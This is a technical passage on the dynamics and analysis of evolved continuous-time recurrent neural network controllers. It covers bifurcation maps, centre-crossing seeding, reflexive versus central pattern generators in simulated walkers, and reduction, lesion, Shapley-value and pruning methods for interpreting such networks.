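The parameter ranges strongly affect how many neurons are active. If biases can lie anywhere from −20 to 20, a single neuron is active in only 13% of cases, and both neurons of a pair in only 7%. Beer and Daniels found that, with this range, a four-neuron network is more likely than a two-neuron network to have exactly two active neurons. Narrowing the range of weights also makes saturation more common. An experimenter can therefore get fewer inert networks by allowing larger weights or limiting biases to a narrower range.

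These figures depend on a convention for where saturation begins. A neuron with a self-weight below 4 has no fold to mark the exact point, so Beer and Daniels replace its S-curve with three straight lines and use the corners as boundaries, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". If self-weights are drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, only about 0.2% (0.3⁵) of five-neuron networks have every self-weight above 4 and so avoid the convention altogether.

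"Active" is also a weak condition, because it means only that a neuron is not permanently stuck. A neuron that flips between 0 and 1 but barely responds to input in between still counts. The weakness matters most in large networks. In a random network of fifty neurons with half of them on, the total input to each neuron varies with a standard deviation of about 29, but the steep part of the neuron's S-curve is only about 4 wide. At any moment, most of the neurons are therefore close to 0 or 1, even though nearly all of them count as active.

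### Codimension

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of independent conditions it imposes on the parameters, and so the number of parameters an experimenter must usually adjust to reach it. Fold and Hopf bifurcations have codimension 1, so varying one parameter is enough to cross them. Folds occur at isolated points when there is one parameter, along curves when there are two, and on surfaces when there are three. Codimension-2 bifurcations require two parameters to take the right values at the same time.

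The single neuron already has one, a cusp, at the point w = 4 and J = −2 where its two folds meet. Beer's 2021 preprint, which appeared in a journal the following year as *Codimension-2 parameter space structure of continuous-time recurrent neural networks*, covers the five codimension-2 bifurcations that an equilibrium can undergo:

| Bifurcation | What happens there | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|
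| Cusp | Two folds meet | 1 |
| Bogdanov–Takens | A fold and a Hopf bifurcation meet, with two zero eigenvalues | 2 |
| Bautin | A Hopf bifurcation switches between producing stable and unstable cycles | 2 |
| Zero-Hopf | A fold coincides with a Hopf bifurcation in another pair of eigenvalues | 3 |
| Double Hopf | Two Hopf bifurcations coincide | 4 |

A random network is very unlikely to land exactly on such a point, but these points determine the structure of the map around them. Several bifurcation curves meet at each point, and general theory predicts the behaviours between the curves. For example, the nested stable and unstable cycles of the previous section occur near a Bautin point, so an analyst who finds such a point knows to look for a rhythm and a stable equilibrium at the same parameter values.

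The largest gap in the map concerns global bifurcations, which rearrange whole trajectories and may not be detectable from the eigenvalues at an equilibrium. For example, a limit cycle can grow until it touches a saddle. As the cycle gets closer, the network spends longer and longer near the saddle each time around, until the rhythm disappears. Beer could follow some global bifurcations from codimension-2 points, since theory guarantees that a curve of global bifurcations starts at every Bogdanov–Takens point. This method misses those that start elsewhere, so a region without local bifurcations may still contain a boundary between rhythm and rest.

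Beer also set all time constants to 1. That leaves the folds where they are but not the Hopf bifurcations. With two neurons, the general condition for a Hopf bifurcation is

$$\frac{w_{11}s_1-1}{\tau_1} + \frac{w_{22}s_2-1}{\tau_2} = 0$$

again provided that the eigenvalues are complex. A slow neuron counts for less in this sum, so changing its time constant can start or stop a rhythm without moving any equilibrium. Evolution usually sets the time constants along with the weights, so the published maps are more reliable about an evolved controller's memory than about its rhythms. Larger networks also make such maps hard to read. For similar networks that update in discrete steps, Haschke and Steil (2004) found that the diagrams become exponentially more complex as neurons are added.

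### Starting evolution at the centre of the map

Daniels observes in *CTRNN Parameter Space* (2006), a plain-language account of his work with Beer, that evolutionary searches often fail and that researchers have little understanding of why. Saturation is one plausible cause. If every neuron that drives a leg is stuck at 0 or 1, the leg doesn't swing. Small mutations usually leave the neurons stuck, so the offspring score equally badly and selection can't favour any of them.

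Experimenters can start the search from better networks. Mathayomchan and Beer (2002), in *Center-Crossing Recurrent Neural Networks for the Evolution of Rhythmic Behavior*, used centre-crossing networks, in which every neuron's S-curve is centred on the range of input that the neuron can receive. The weights can be anything, and the biases follow from them:

$$\theta_i = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}$$

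The sum includes the neuron's own self-weight. If every output is 0.5, neuron i receives half the sum of its incoming weights, and the bias cancels this input. Every neuron then rests at the steepest point of its S-curve. Mathayomchan and Beer describe this as the nullclines, or the surfaces that replace them in larger networks, crossing at their centres of symmetry. The two-neuron oscillator of the previous section was a centre-crossing network, since its biases of −2.75 and −1.75 are minus half the neurons' summed incoming weights of 5.5 and 3.5.

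This choice of biases also puts the network in the middle of the region where all neurons are active. When all the other neurons are active, the lower boundary for neuron i is the left edge of its own band minus its positive incoming weights, and the upper boundary is the right edge minus its negative ones. The two edges add up to −w_ii, so the midpoint of the boundaries is minus half the sum of all the weights into neuron i, including w_ii. A random network is seldom close to this midpoint. If biases range from −10 to 10, the chance that a given bias falls within 2 units of the right value is at most one in five, and the chance that all five biases in a five-neuron network do so is at most about one in 3,000.

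At the central equilibrium, every neuron's sigmoid has a slope of 1/4. With time constants of 1, this equilibrium is unstable if the weight matrix has an eigenvalue with a real part above 4. The eigenvalues of a random matrix with weights between −10 and 10 typically fill a disc of radius about 10√(N/3). For five neurons this is roughly 13, although the estimate is crude for such a small network. The central equilibrium is therefore usually unstable. The network may then oscillate, but it may also settle into one of several stable states, so centring the biases does not guarantee a rhythm.

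Mathayomchan and Beer compared evolutionary searches that started from random networks with searches that started from centre-crossing ones. The task was simple walking, which requires oscillation. The centre-crossing searches produced high-scoring rhythmic circuits significantly more often and in fewer generations, especially when mutations were small. This fits the saturation explanation, since only a large mutation can move a network out of an inert region.

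The paper suggests that seeding may often help because evolution can easily reach a wider range of dynamics from the centre. The walking results support this for rhythms. A task that needs a steady response or a reliable switch might gain less, because its solutions may lie nearer the edge of the active region. Seeding also sets the biases only in the first generation, and mutation and selection can then move them anywhere.

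Buckley and Bullock (2008) describe work by Williams on homeostatic plasticity, a feedback rule by which each neuron adjusts its own bias and sensitivity until its input tends to lie in the middle of its S-curve. Williams found that this rule drives whole networks towards the centre-crossing configuration without an experimenter setting their biases. Daniels hoped to use the map of saturated regions to guide evolutionary searches towards the more interesting parts of parameter space, but he and Beer did little more than discuss ways of doing this at the end of the project.

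## Testing whether a walker is driven by its senses or by an internal rhythm

A walker's rhythm can come from its neural network alone or from a loop between the network, the legs and the sensors. Some networks oscillate even without sensory input, and the legs follow. In others, each leg movement changes a sensor reading, which triggers the next movement, so the rhythm stops if anything breaks the loop. Biologists long disagreed about how much animals rely on each mechanism. In *Hexapod Gait Control by a Neural Network*, Porcino (1990) still called it an open question whether gait came from sensory input or central control, and tried to reconcile the two positions in his six-legged design. For an evolved walker, an experimenter can determine directly which mechanism drives it by holding the leg at any angle or cutting any connection.

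### The leg, its network and the six-legged body

Beer and Gallagher's 1992 paper introduced the insect-like walker used in much of this analysis. Each leg has a foot that is either up or down, separate controls for swinging forwards and backwards, and a sensor that measures the leg's angle. Five CTRNN neurons control the leg. Three are motor neurons, one for the foot and one for each direction of swing, and the other two are interneurons, which connect only to other neurons. Every neuron connects to all five, including itself, and receives the sensor reading through its own weight. Each leg's controller therefore has 40 parameters, made up of 25 connection weights, five sensor weights, five biases and five time constants.

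Gallagher and Beer's *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* describes the physics of a later one-legged agent. The swing controls move the leg when the foot is up and push the body along when the foot is down. They can push the body only while the leg is within 30° of its middle position, and the body stops immediately whenever the foot lifts or the leg stretches beyond about 57°. A step therefore has a stance phase, in which the body moves, and a swing phase, in which the leg returns for the next stance.

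The 1992 walker's score was the distance it travelled forwards in a fixed time. A one-legged body starts every stance from a standstill, so under a constant push, a stance that lasts twice as long carries it four times as far. Brief stances therefore score badly, but a stance that lasts too long overstretches the leg. Most of the task is lifting and lowering the foot at the right leg angles.

For the six-legged version, Beer and Gallagher used six copies of the leg controller, 30 neurons in all, and linked corresponding neurons in neighbouring legs. The copies share their 40 parameters, and the links add ten more, five for those across the body and five for those along it. The body has to stay balanced on whichever feet are down, so the distance score rewards coordination between legs. Evolution produced the tripod gait common in fast-walking insects, in which the front and rear legs on one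 side step together with the middle leg on the other.

### Three conditions of evolution

Beer and Gallagher varied how often the angle sensor worked during evolution. When it always worked, evolution produced reflexive pattern generators, which need the sensor to walk. When it never worked, evolution produced central pattern generators, which oscillate on their own. When it worked only some of the time, evolution produced mixed pattern generators, which can walk without the sensor but use it when it works.

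Selection accounts for the difference. If the sensor works in every trial, selection penalizes neither a controller that fails without it nor one that generates its own rhythm, so dependence on the sensor can evolve but doesn't have to. The conditions under which a controller evolved can therefore suggest its mechanism, but the analyst still has to analyze the controller's dynamics to identify it.

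Mixed controllers evolve repeatedly. *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking* (Gallagher, 2001) summarises the analysis of nearly 400 single-leg controllers, evolved with unreliable sensing and with bodies whose physical properties could change. It reports general principles behind the operation of all the resulting mixed pattern generators. *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (Beer, Chiel and Gallagher, 1999) reports that central pattern generators also share principles despite wide variation in their connections.

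### Clamping the leg

In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (1995), Beer examined the walkers by frozen-input analysis, holding the leg's angle input constant. With a reflexive controller, the network has only equilibria at each fixed angle. It settles at outputs that put the foot down and swing the leg back when the leg is far forward, and at outputs that lift the foot and swing the leg forwards when the leg is far back. In a freely moving agent, the network can't stay at either equilibrium, because each one's outputs move the leg towards the angle at which the other takes over. The limit cycle therefore exists only in the coupled system of network and leg. A central pattern generator, by contrast, keeps cycling when the leg is held still.

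In theory, a reflexive walker needs only one neuron, such as the bistable neuron with a self-weight of 8 and a bias of −4, receiving the leg's angle (in radians, positive when the leg is forward) through a sensor weight of 4. When the neuron is on, the foot is down and the leg pushes back; when it is off, the foot is up and the leg swings forwards. The neuron's two folds, at net inputs of −2.93 and −5.07, correspond to leg angles of about 15° forward and 15° back. Because of this hysteresis, the neuron stays on as the leg sweeps back until somewhere past 15° behind, then stays off as the leg returns until somewhere past 15° in front.

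When the sensor reading is fixed at zero, this neuron stays on or off indefinitely, so the leg either pushes back until it overstretches or hangs in the air.

### A swing that looks spontaneous

An evolved agent with the same kind of mechanism shows how misleading behaviour alone can be. Gallagher and Beer evolved a one-legged agent to walk left or right to catch falling objects. Its network had 22 neurons: 15 that took readings from an array of proximity sensors, four interneurons, and three motor neurons for leftward swing, rightward swing and the foot. Two angle sensors measured the leg's position. With objects 10 units wide, the best agent from five evolutionary runs missed by about 1.2 units (root mean square) on the six starting positions used in evolution and by about 3 on 2,000 random ones.

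When no object is in view, this agent stands still with its foot raised and swings its leg back and forth. Gallagher and Beer selectively removed neurons and traced the swinging primarily to the two swing motor neurons and the angle sensors, although it looks like the work of a central pattern generator because nothing outside the agent prompts it. The leg's movement carries this pair of neurons through a range of angles in which the circuit has several stable states. Like the paper-and-pencil neuron, the circuit has only one equilibrium on one side of this range and a different one on the other.

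Lowering the foot turns the leg's swing into a step. During the idle swing, an interneuron on each side of the body inhibits the foot's motor neuron, which therefore oscillates too weakly to lower the foot. When an object crosses certain proximity sensors on the left, they switch off the left interneuron. The foot comes down, and the leg pushes the body towards the object. The interneuron's activity is locked to the leg's swing, so the sensors can switch it off only while the leg is swinging to the left. This timing ensures that the step is towards the object. Once the foot's motor neuron is on, it excites the interneuron, which switches back on and restores the idle swing until a sensor detects the object again.

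This account explains why the agent waits longer before responding to some objects than to others, and why it sometimes pauses between steps. Of its 15 proximity sensors, only the central one and two on each side have any effect, so the agent does not detect an object in the gaps between them until the object falls far enough to cross one of them. When the object reaches the central sensor, strong inhibition of the swing neurons shifts the rhythm into a mode in which the foot neuron stays below its threshold. The agent then stops underneath the object while its leg keeps swinging.

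The best agents of the other four runs also had a swing driven by the angle sensors, but they differed in which proximity sensors mattered and in how the interneurons switched the swing to walking. All five agents evolved with the angle sensors working throughout, so the result fits the pattern of the 1992 conditions. However, Gallagher and Beer do not report how much of the swing remains after each removal, and their word "primarily" allows for some contribution from the rest of the network.

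### Removing or delaying the sensor

Clamping shows what a network can do at each angle. To find out how much the walking depends on feedback, the analyst measures how far the agent walks with its sensor and then without it. Removing the sensor costs the one-neuron walker all of its distance, a mixed controller part of it, and a network that ignores its sensor none.

Delaying the sensor signal gives finer information than removing it because the loop stays closed. Suppose the one-neuron walker's leg moves at a constant speed and the neuron switches as soon as the reading passes a fold. If the reading arrives late by a time D, the leg moves past the switching angle for a time D and takes another D to return. This happens at both ends of the swing, so each full cycle lasts 4D longer. A central pattern generator without a working sensor keeps its old period. In a mixed controller, a short delay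 may mainly shift the network's timing relative to the leg, which can still reduce the distance walked.

The analyst should record neural activity as well as distance walked, because a controller can keep oscillating after its sensor is removed but at a period that does not suit its leg. The leg then overstretches and the body hardly moves. Such a controller looks reflexive if judged only by distance, but neural recordings would show an intact rhythm with the wrong timing.

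### How the leg entrains a rhythm

A mixed controller has its own rhythm, and the leg adjusts it. This adjustment is called entrainment: a rhythm changes its timing until it keeps step with another. An experimenter can test for it by moving the leg back and forth at a chosen rate, whatever the motor neurons command, and checking whether the network falls into step. For a weak influence, the standard theory of oscillators describes the outcome with one equation:

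$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = \Delta\omega - K\sin\psi$$

Here ψ is how far the leg's cycle runs ahead of the network's, Δω is the leg's rate minus the network's own rate, and K is the strength of the sensor's influence. If the difference in rates is smaller than K, the leg entrains the network, meaning that ψ settles at a constant value and the two move at the same rate. Suppose K is 10% of the network's own rate. A leg moving 5% slower than the network's own rate then entrains it and stays a twelfth of a cycle behind. If the leg is 15% slower, it fails to entrain the network, and the two keep drifting in and out of step.

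By contrast, the one-neuron walker's reflexive controller follows a leg that moves ten or a hundred times more slowly than usual, because the controller switches only when the leg reaches the next switching angle. Moving the leg very slowly therefore shows whether the leg's movement creates the rhythm or only adjusts it.

Entrainment is useful when the body changes. If a leg doubles in length and the push stays the same, each stance can cover twice the distance but takes √2 times as long to do so. A reflexive controller lengthens its stance automatically because it switches by angle. A central pattern generator with a fixed period ends the stance after the old interval, halfway through the available distance. If the leg becomes shorter, the fixed stance lasts too long, and the body coasts or stops. If the mixed controller's whole step scales in the same way, a sensory influence of 10% lets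 it match legs from about 17% shorter to 23% longer than the one that suits its own rhythm. Outside that range, it needs a stronger sensory influence. These figures are only a rough guide because the network and the leg affect each other continuously in a walking agent.

Gallagher and Beer observed an adjustment of this kind without changing the leg. Their agent's idle swing was symmetrical, but when it walked, the stance and swing phases differed in duration because a leg has to move the whole body while it is on the ground and only itself while it is in the air.

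Other researchers have selected controllers for their ability to entrain. Reeve (1999), in *Generating walking behaviours in legged robots*, chose continuous-time networks for simulated three-dimensional robots because such networks can entrain to the robot's movement. He wanted walking to be an attractor of the coupled system, so that a simple higher-level controller would only need to steer it and set its speed. The quadruped in *Central pattern generators evolved for real-time adaptation to rhythmic stimuli* (2022) synchronises its walking with a range of external rhythms. Most legged robots lack this flexibility because their designers set the period of oscillation explicitly.

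### Where a single removal test goes wrong

Reflexive and central controllers are the ends of a range, and changing one weight can move a network along it. The two-neuron oscillator from earlier, with self-weights of 4.5, oscillates when neuron 1 receives an input between −0.25 and 0.25. Beyond about ±0.56, the input holds neuron 1 on or off whatever neuron 2 does, and the network comes to rest. The leg's angle can supply this input through a sensor weight. The table gives the network's behaviour for several values of that weight, with the one-neuron walker for comparison.

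| Network and sensor weight | Sensor removed | Leg clamped 20° forward | Leg clamped 20° back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, 4 | Rests, on or off | Rests, on | Rests, off |
| Two neurons, 0 | Oscillates | Oscillates | Oscillates |
| Two neurons, 0.4 | Oscillates | Oscillates | Oscillates |
| Two neurons, 4 | Oscillates | Rests, neuron 1 on | Rests, neuron 1 off |
| Two neurons, 2, neuron 1's bias lowered by 0.75 | Rests | Oscillates | Rests |

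Removing the sensor is equivalent to holding its reading at zero, so the test covers only one column. It classifies the networks with sensor weights of 0, 0.4 and 4 as driven by an internal rhythm, but the one with a weight of 4 has no rhythm of its own once the leg is more than about 8° from its middle position. If that leg swings through its full range, the network spends much of each step moving toward one equilibrium or the other, as a reflexive controller does. The test also misclassifies the network in the bottom row as reflexive, because that network doesn't oscillate without the sensor, although it does at a steady forward reading.

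The same confusion can arise with animals. Reeve describes cats whose spinal cord has been cut just below the brain. A simple excitatory signal sent down the cord makes them walk, and a stronger signal makes them walk faster. The signal does not have to supply the rhythm, but the cats need it to walk. An experimenter who removed all input and saw no movement could wrongly conclude that the spinal cord cannot generate a rhythm.

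The effect of removing a sensor can also depend on the network's state at that moment. A network with both a stable equilibrium and a stable limit cycle might continue its rhythm if it loses the sensor mid-stride, but fail to start from rest without it. Reeve therefore tested the two abilities separately, removing sensors from a robot that was already walking and from one that had not yet started.

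If one leg of a six-legged walker keeps stepping after the analyst removes its angle sensor, its controller may have a rhythm of its own, or it may be receiving a rhythm driven by its neighbours' sensors. Removing all six sensors at once rules out the neighbours' sensors. But two connected legs may sustain a rhythm that neither could produce alone, so the analyst also has to cut the connections between the legs and test each controller separately.

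## Simplifying a network so that it can be analysed

A leg controller isolated from the other five legs has five neurons, so its state space has five dimensions. Nobody can draw its nullclines, and the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which can guarantee a rhythm in two dimensions, no longer applies. Analysts therefore look for a smaller system that behaves in nearly the same way. They can study a few neurons at a time, assume that the fast neurons have already settled, hold the states of some neurons constant, plot only the directions in which the state varies most, or remove parts that seem to have little effect. Each method relies on an assumption that may be false for a given network, and most of the methods give a clear result even when the assumption is false.

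### Dynamical modules

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher evolved central pattern generators for walking in which most neurons are saturated at any moment, so the walking cycle breaks into stages. In each stage, a few neurons move together from one nearly stable state to another while their input from the other neurons stays almost constant. The researchers call such a group a dynamical module. If two of the five neurons are moving, the analyst can treat the network during that stage as a two-neuron network with fixed inputs. Once those neurons reach their new state, their outputs change the input to other neurons, and the next module starts to move.

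The simplest module is one neuron without a self-connection. With constant input, its state relaxes exponentially from a starting value y₀ towards a target y∞:

$$y(t) = y_\infty + (y_0 - y_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The stage ends when the state passes a threshold y*, where the neuron's output sets off the next module. Setting y(t) equal to y* and solving for t gives the length of the stage:

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{y_0 - y_\infty}{y^* - y_\infty}$$

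With a time constant of 2, a start of −4, a target of 4 and a threshold of 0, the stage lasts 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The threshold comes from the fold calculation for the next module. For example, if the next neuron has a self-weight of 8 and a bias of −6, and receives the first neuron's output through a weight of 6, it switches on when its net input passes −2.93. This happens when the first neuron's output passes 0.51, which corresponds to a state of about 0.05 if the first neuron has no bias.

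Adding up the durations of the stages gives the rhythm's period. The formula also predicts how changing the parameters affects a stage. A time constant 10% longer makes the stage 10% longer. Lowering the target from 4 to 1 more than doubles the duration, to 3.22, and lowering it to 0.1 increases the duration to 7.43. If the target drops to 0, the neuron never passes its threshold and the rhythm stops. Raising the time constant from 2 to 3 and lowering the threshold to −1.04 cancel out, so the stage still lasts 1.39.

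Beer, Chiel and Gallagher used modules to explain quantitatively how long each phase lasts in an evolved circuit, to work out which connections the circuit could have, and to predict how changing its parameters would affect it. They also found coordinated changes that left the rhythm essentially unchanged, which helps explain how controllers with very different connections can share the same principles. The predictions are stronger evidence than the explanation of phase durations, because many descriptions can fit the timing of a known rhythm, but most of them will fail when a parameter changes.

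A ring of three neurons shows how the accuracy of a module account depends on saturation. Each neuron inhibits the next with weight −w and has a bias of w/2, a time constant of 1 and no self-connection. If the outputs were always exactly 0 or 1, each neuron would switch T time constants after the one before it, where T = ln(2 − e^(−2T)), which gives T ≈ 0.48. A cycle contains six switches, so the predicted period is 2.89 for any w. With the real S-curve, the ring oscillates only if w is above 8. Just above 8, the period is 2π/√3, or about 3.63, so the prediction is 20% too short. The prediction improves as w grows because the neurons' outputs spend less of the cycle between 0 and 1. Below 8, the ring comes to rest, but the formula still gives a period of 2.89.

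An analyst should therefore record the outputs and check that the neurons outside the module stay near 0 or 1 during each stage. A module must also include any feedback loop that is active while the module's state is changing. For example, in the one-neuron memory from earlier, with a self-weight of 8 and a bias of −4, an input of +2 brings the neuron's state, measured from the bias, up to 0 after about 3.1 time constants. An analyst who froze the neuron's feedback to itself at its starting value would calculate a target of −1.83 and conclude that the state never reaches 0.

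### Fast and slow neurons

If one neuron changes much faster than another, the analyst can treat the fast neuron as always at equilibrium for the slow neuron's current output. This removes the fast neuron's differential equation. For example, let neuron 1 have a self-weight of 8, a bias of −2 and a time constant of 1. Neuron 2 has no self-connection, a bias of −4 and a time constant of 100. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 8, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −4.

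While neuron 1 is on, the output of neuron 2 rises slowly. When it reaches 0.77, the net input to neuron 1 has fallen to −5.07, the edge of its bistable band, and neuron 1 switches off. The output of neuron 2 then falls to 0.23, where neuron 1 switches back on. The relaxation formula would give 62 time units for each half of the cycle if neuron 1 were fully saturated throughout. However, the output of neuron 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.85 before it switches off, which slows neuron 2. Including this effect gives 68 units per half and about 137 for the cycle.

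Even this figure is too low, because a neuron's state changes slowly near the point where its equilibrium has just disappeared. The standard estimate for a slow passage through a fold adds about 15 time units to each switch and roughly a fifth to the period, even though the two time constants differ by a factor of 100. Making neuron 2 another ten times slower reduces the error, as a share of the period, by a factor of only about 4.6. Comparing time constants is therefore not enough. The analyst has to compare how quickly the fast neuron settles near its folds with how quickly its input changes there, or run both the full and reduced networks and compare their periods.

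Boddhu and Gallagher (2012), in *Qualitative Functional Decomposition Analysis of Evolved Neuromorphic Flight Controllers*, applied a related idea to controllers for a flapping-wing robot. They grouped activity by frequency to divide each evolved controller into functional blocks that they could explain. They call the result qualitative. A shared frequency is weak evidence of a shared function, because a neuron that entrains another will have the same frequency as it even if the two contribute to flight in different ways.

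### Clamping

Clamping a walker's angle sensor, as in the previous section, uses angles that the leg passes through, but a neuron's average output may be a value that the neuron hardly ever takes.

In the fast–slow pair, the output of neuron 2 averages 0.5. Clamping it there gives neuron 1 a net input of −4, in the middle of its bistable band, so neuron 1 stays on or off indefinitely and looks like a memory. With neuron 2 clamped at 0.2, neuron 1 can only be on, and at 0.8 it can only be off. An analyst who tried only one value could reach any of these three conclusions and would miss the oscillation. Trying a series of values along the cycle reveals the hysteresis, from which the analyst can reconstruct the oscillation.

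An alternative is to record the neuron's output during normal behaviour and play the recording back in place of the live neuron. The rest of the network then receives a realistic signal but can no longer influence it. If a small disturbance dies away in the intact agent but persists during playback, the recovery depended on feedback through the replaced neuron.

### Projecting onto a few directions

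Principal component analysis finds the directions in state space along which a network's recorded activity varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the activity along the first two or three components gives a picture of a network of any size, and analysts of large trained networks often mark the equilibria on such a plot.

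The method assumes that large movements matter more than small ones, which can be wrong. Suppose neuron A's state steps between −0.5 and 0.5, so that its output alternates between 0.38 and 0.62. Through a weight of 10, this changes the input to neuron B by 2.4. If neuron B has a self-weight of 8 and a suitable bias, the change is enough to switch it on and off, and its state jumps between about −5.2 and 5.2. Neuron B then accounts for more than 99% of the variance. A plot of the first component would show neuron B's jumps but leave out neuron A, which causes them.

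Saturation causes the opposite error. A state that moves from 5 to 12 contributes a lot of variance, but the neuron's output rises only from 0.993 to nearly 1, which has little effect on the other neurons. Analysing outputs instead of states avoids this error.

With a constant input, two trajectories cannot cross in the full state space. If they cross in the plot and continue in different directions, something outside the plotted components determines where they go. A more direct check is to push the network slightly along a discarded direction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

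### Why removing one neuron at a time misleads

Lesions can show which neurons a simplified network has to keep. The usual procedure is to remove one neuron, measure how much worse the agent does, and put the neuron back before removing the next. Gallagher and Beer used lesions to find the source of their one-legged agent's idle swing.

Removing neurons one at a time to find out which are needed fails if one neuron can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose either of two neurons can lower a foot on its own. The agent can still walk after losing either one, because the other still lowers the foot. Single lesions therefore make both neurons seem unnecessary, but an agent that loses both cannot walk.

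Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel Aviv University developed methods that combine many lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, gave each neuron i a contribution cᵢ and predicted the performance of any damaged network, as a fraction of the intact network's, from

$$\text{predicted performance} = f\!\left(\sum_i m_i c_i\right)$$

where mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and f is a function that never decreases. Their algorithm fits f while holding the contributions fixed, then fits the contributions while holding f fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. For the two backup neurons, both contributions are 0.5 and f is already 1 when the sum is 0.5. If the agent needed both neurons, the contributions would be the same, but f would stay at 0 until the sum reached 1.

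The algorithm was first tested on a ten-neuron network built to be difficult. Ranking neurons by how closely their activity followed performance gave a high rank to a neuron that had no effect. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that could replace one another. The algorithm, fitted to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, identified every neuron that mattered. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the measured results.

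The researchers then analysed three evolved controllers of foraging agents. In each, a "command neuron" had emerged that switched the network between two very different modes of behaviour, and the algorithm assigned it a large contribution. To measure feedback from the motor neurons, the researchers cut these neurons' connections to the rest of the network but let them keep driving the agent. The motor neurons' contributions were near zero in an agent with a position sensor and much larger in two agents whose memory depended on this feedback. On 100 test combinations for each controller, the correlations between predicted and measured performance ranged from 0.992 to 0.9999.

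These correlations are less impressive than they look. The test combinations ranged from no damage to complete destruction, and badly damaged networks presumably all score close to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had also already worked out the controllers by other means, so the algorithm only had to confirm an existing explanation. Its formula also cannot represent some circuits. Suppose neurons A and B can do a job together, and so can C and D, but no other pair can. The contributions of the two working pairs have the same total as those of the failing pairs A–C and B–D, so no set of contributions can put both working pairs above both failing ones. The algorithm must then mispredict some combinations, and comparing its predictions with measured results would reveal the problem.

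### Averaging over combinations of lesions

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, replaced the fitted formula with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are neurons and the payoff is the agent's performance. If v(S) is the performance when only the neurons in set S are intact, the contribution of neuron i in a network of N neurons is

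$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the improvement in performance from adding neuron i to the neurons in S. The fraction in front weights each set so that the sum equals an average over every possible order of removing the neurons. The backup pair has two possible orders. In both, removing the first neuron has no effect and removing the second eliminates performance, so each neuron receives half the credit. The contributions always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every neuron removed, and a neuron that never affects performance receives zero.

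The Shapley value hides something too, as three two-neuron circuits with full performance set at 1 show:

| Circuit | Loss from removing one neuron | Shapley value of each neuron | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both neurons are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each neuron does half the job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The circuits work differently, but their neurons' contributions are identical. The last column distinguishes the circuits by showing what the neurons achieve together minus what they achieve separately. A negative number means that the neurons are redundant. Ruppin's group therefore measured interactions between neurons as well as their contributions.

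The main difficulty is the number of trials. A network of N neurons has 2^N combinations of lesions, which is 1,024 for the ten-neuron network but about 4.2 million for Gallagher and Beer's 22-neuron walker. At one second per trial, the walker would take 49 days. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* notes that earlier versions of the method required the network's performance for all combinations, or at least an approximation of it. Sampling needs far fewer trials. The analyst removes the neurons one at a time in a random order, credits each drop in performance to the neuron just removed, and averages over many orders. With 22 neurons, 100 orders take about 2,100 trials. If removing a neuron never improves performance, the standard error of each contribution is then at most 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many orders.

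Another way to save trials is to remove whole groups of neurons. A network of 100 neurons in five groups has only 32 combinations of group lesions. The analyst has to choose the groups well, because removing a group that mixes several functions gives a result that is hard to interpret. Natural groups sometimes exist. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes research on networks trained on many tasks, in which damage to one module affected only a related set of tasks.

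Ruppin's group used the Shapley method on several kinds of evolved agent, including the counting agents in Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin's *Neural Processing of Counting*. Because the method does not depend on the network equation, Dixit and colleagues (2025) were able to apply it to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*. They calculated each unit's contribution to every part of the output instead of to a single score.

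Even an exact Shapley value does not explain what a neuron does. For example, a neuron whose output stays at 1 carries no information about the world. But if it feeds another neuron through a weight of 4, silencing it removes 4 units of input, which may stop the agent, so it can receive a large Shapley value. Clamping its output at 1 would change nothing. Repeating the lesion analysis with clamping instead of silencing, and comparing the results, would separate the neurons in the network that supply constant input from those whose changes in output matter.

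### Pruning

Pruning permanently deletes neurons or connections, leaving a smaller network to analyse. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues proposed deleting elements in order of their contribution, starting with the smallest. Their aim was to improve the network, but the same order is also useful for analysis. Single-lesion scores would be a poor guide because two elements that can each replace the other both score zero, yet deleting both destroys the behaviour. Deleting a saturated neuron also requires adjusting the biases of the neurons it feeds, as before.

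Pruning relies on test trials that include every situation in which a neuron might matter. The choice of trials greatly affected the results for Gallagher and Beer's walkers. Of their three best agents, the one with the largest mean squared error on the six starting positions used in evolution had the smallest on the 2,000 random ones. Its error fell from 12.73 to 6.87, while another agent's rose from 1.65 to 33.42. Someone who tested a pruned walker on only the six positions could easily delete a neuron that it needed for the others. The pruned network should be tested in control of the body, from new starting positions and with disturbances, and compared with the original on each trial as well as on average.

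One can also rebuild the controller by hand from the explanation, as Pasemann and colleagues did for their obstacle avoider. *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots* works towards hand-designed controllers in the same way, partly because evolved controllers often fail in scenarios only slightly different from the ones they evolved in. A rebuilt controller that handles such scenarios better may be more useful than the original, but it no longer models the original accurately.

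### Stimulating neurons instead of removing them

Neuroscientists also learn what neurons do by stimulating them and watching how the animal's behaviour changes. *Through Neural Stimulation to Behavior Manipulation* (2010), by a group that included Stoianov and Zorzi, applies an analogous method to evolved and other dynamical models of cognition. The paper first applies two conventional analyses to a well-known model of categorical perception, to show how hard such models are to understand with existing methods. The stimulation method then gives new insights into how the model works.

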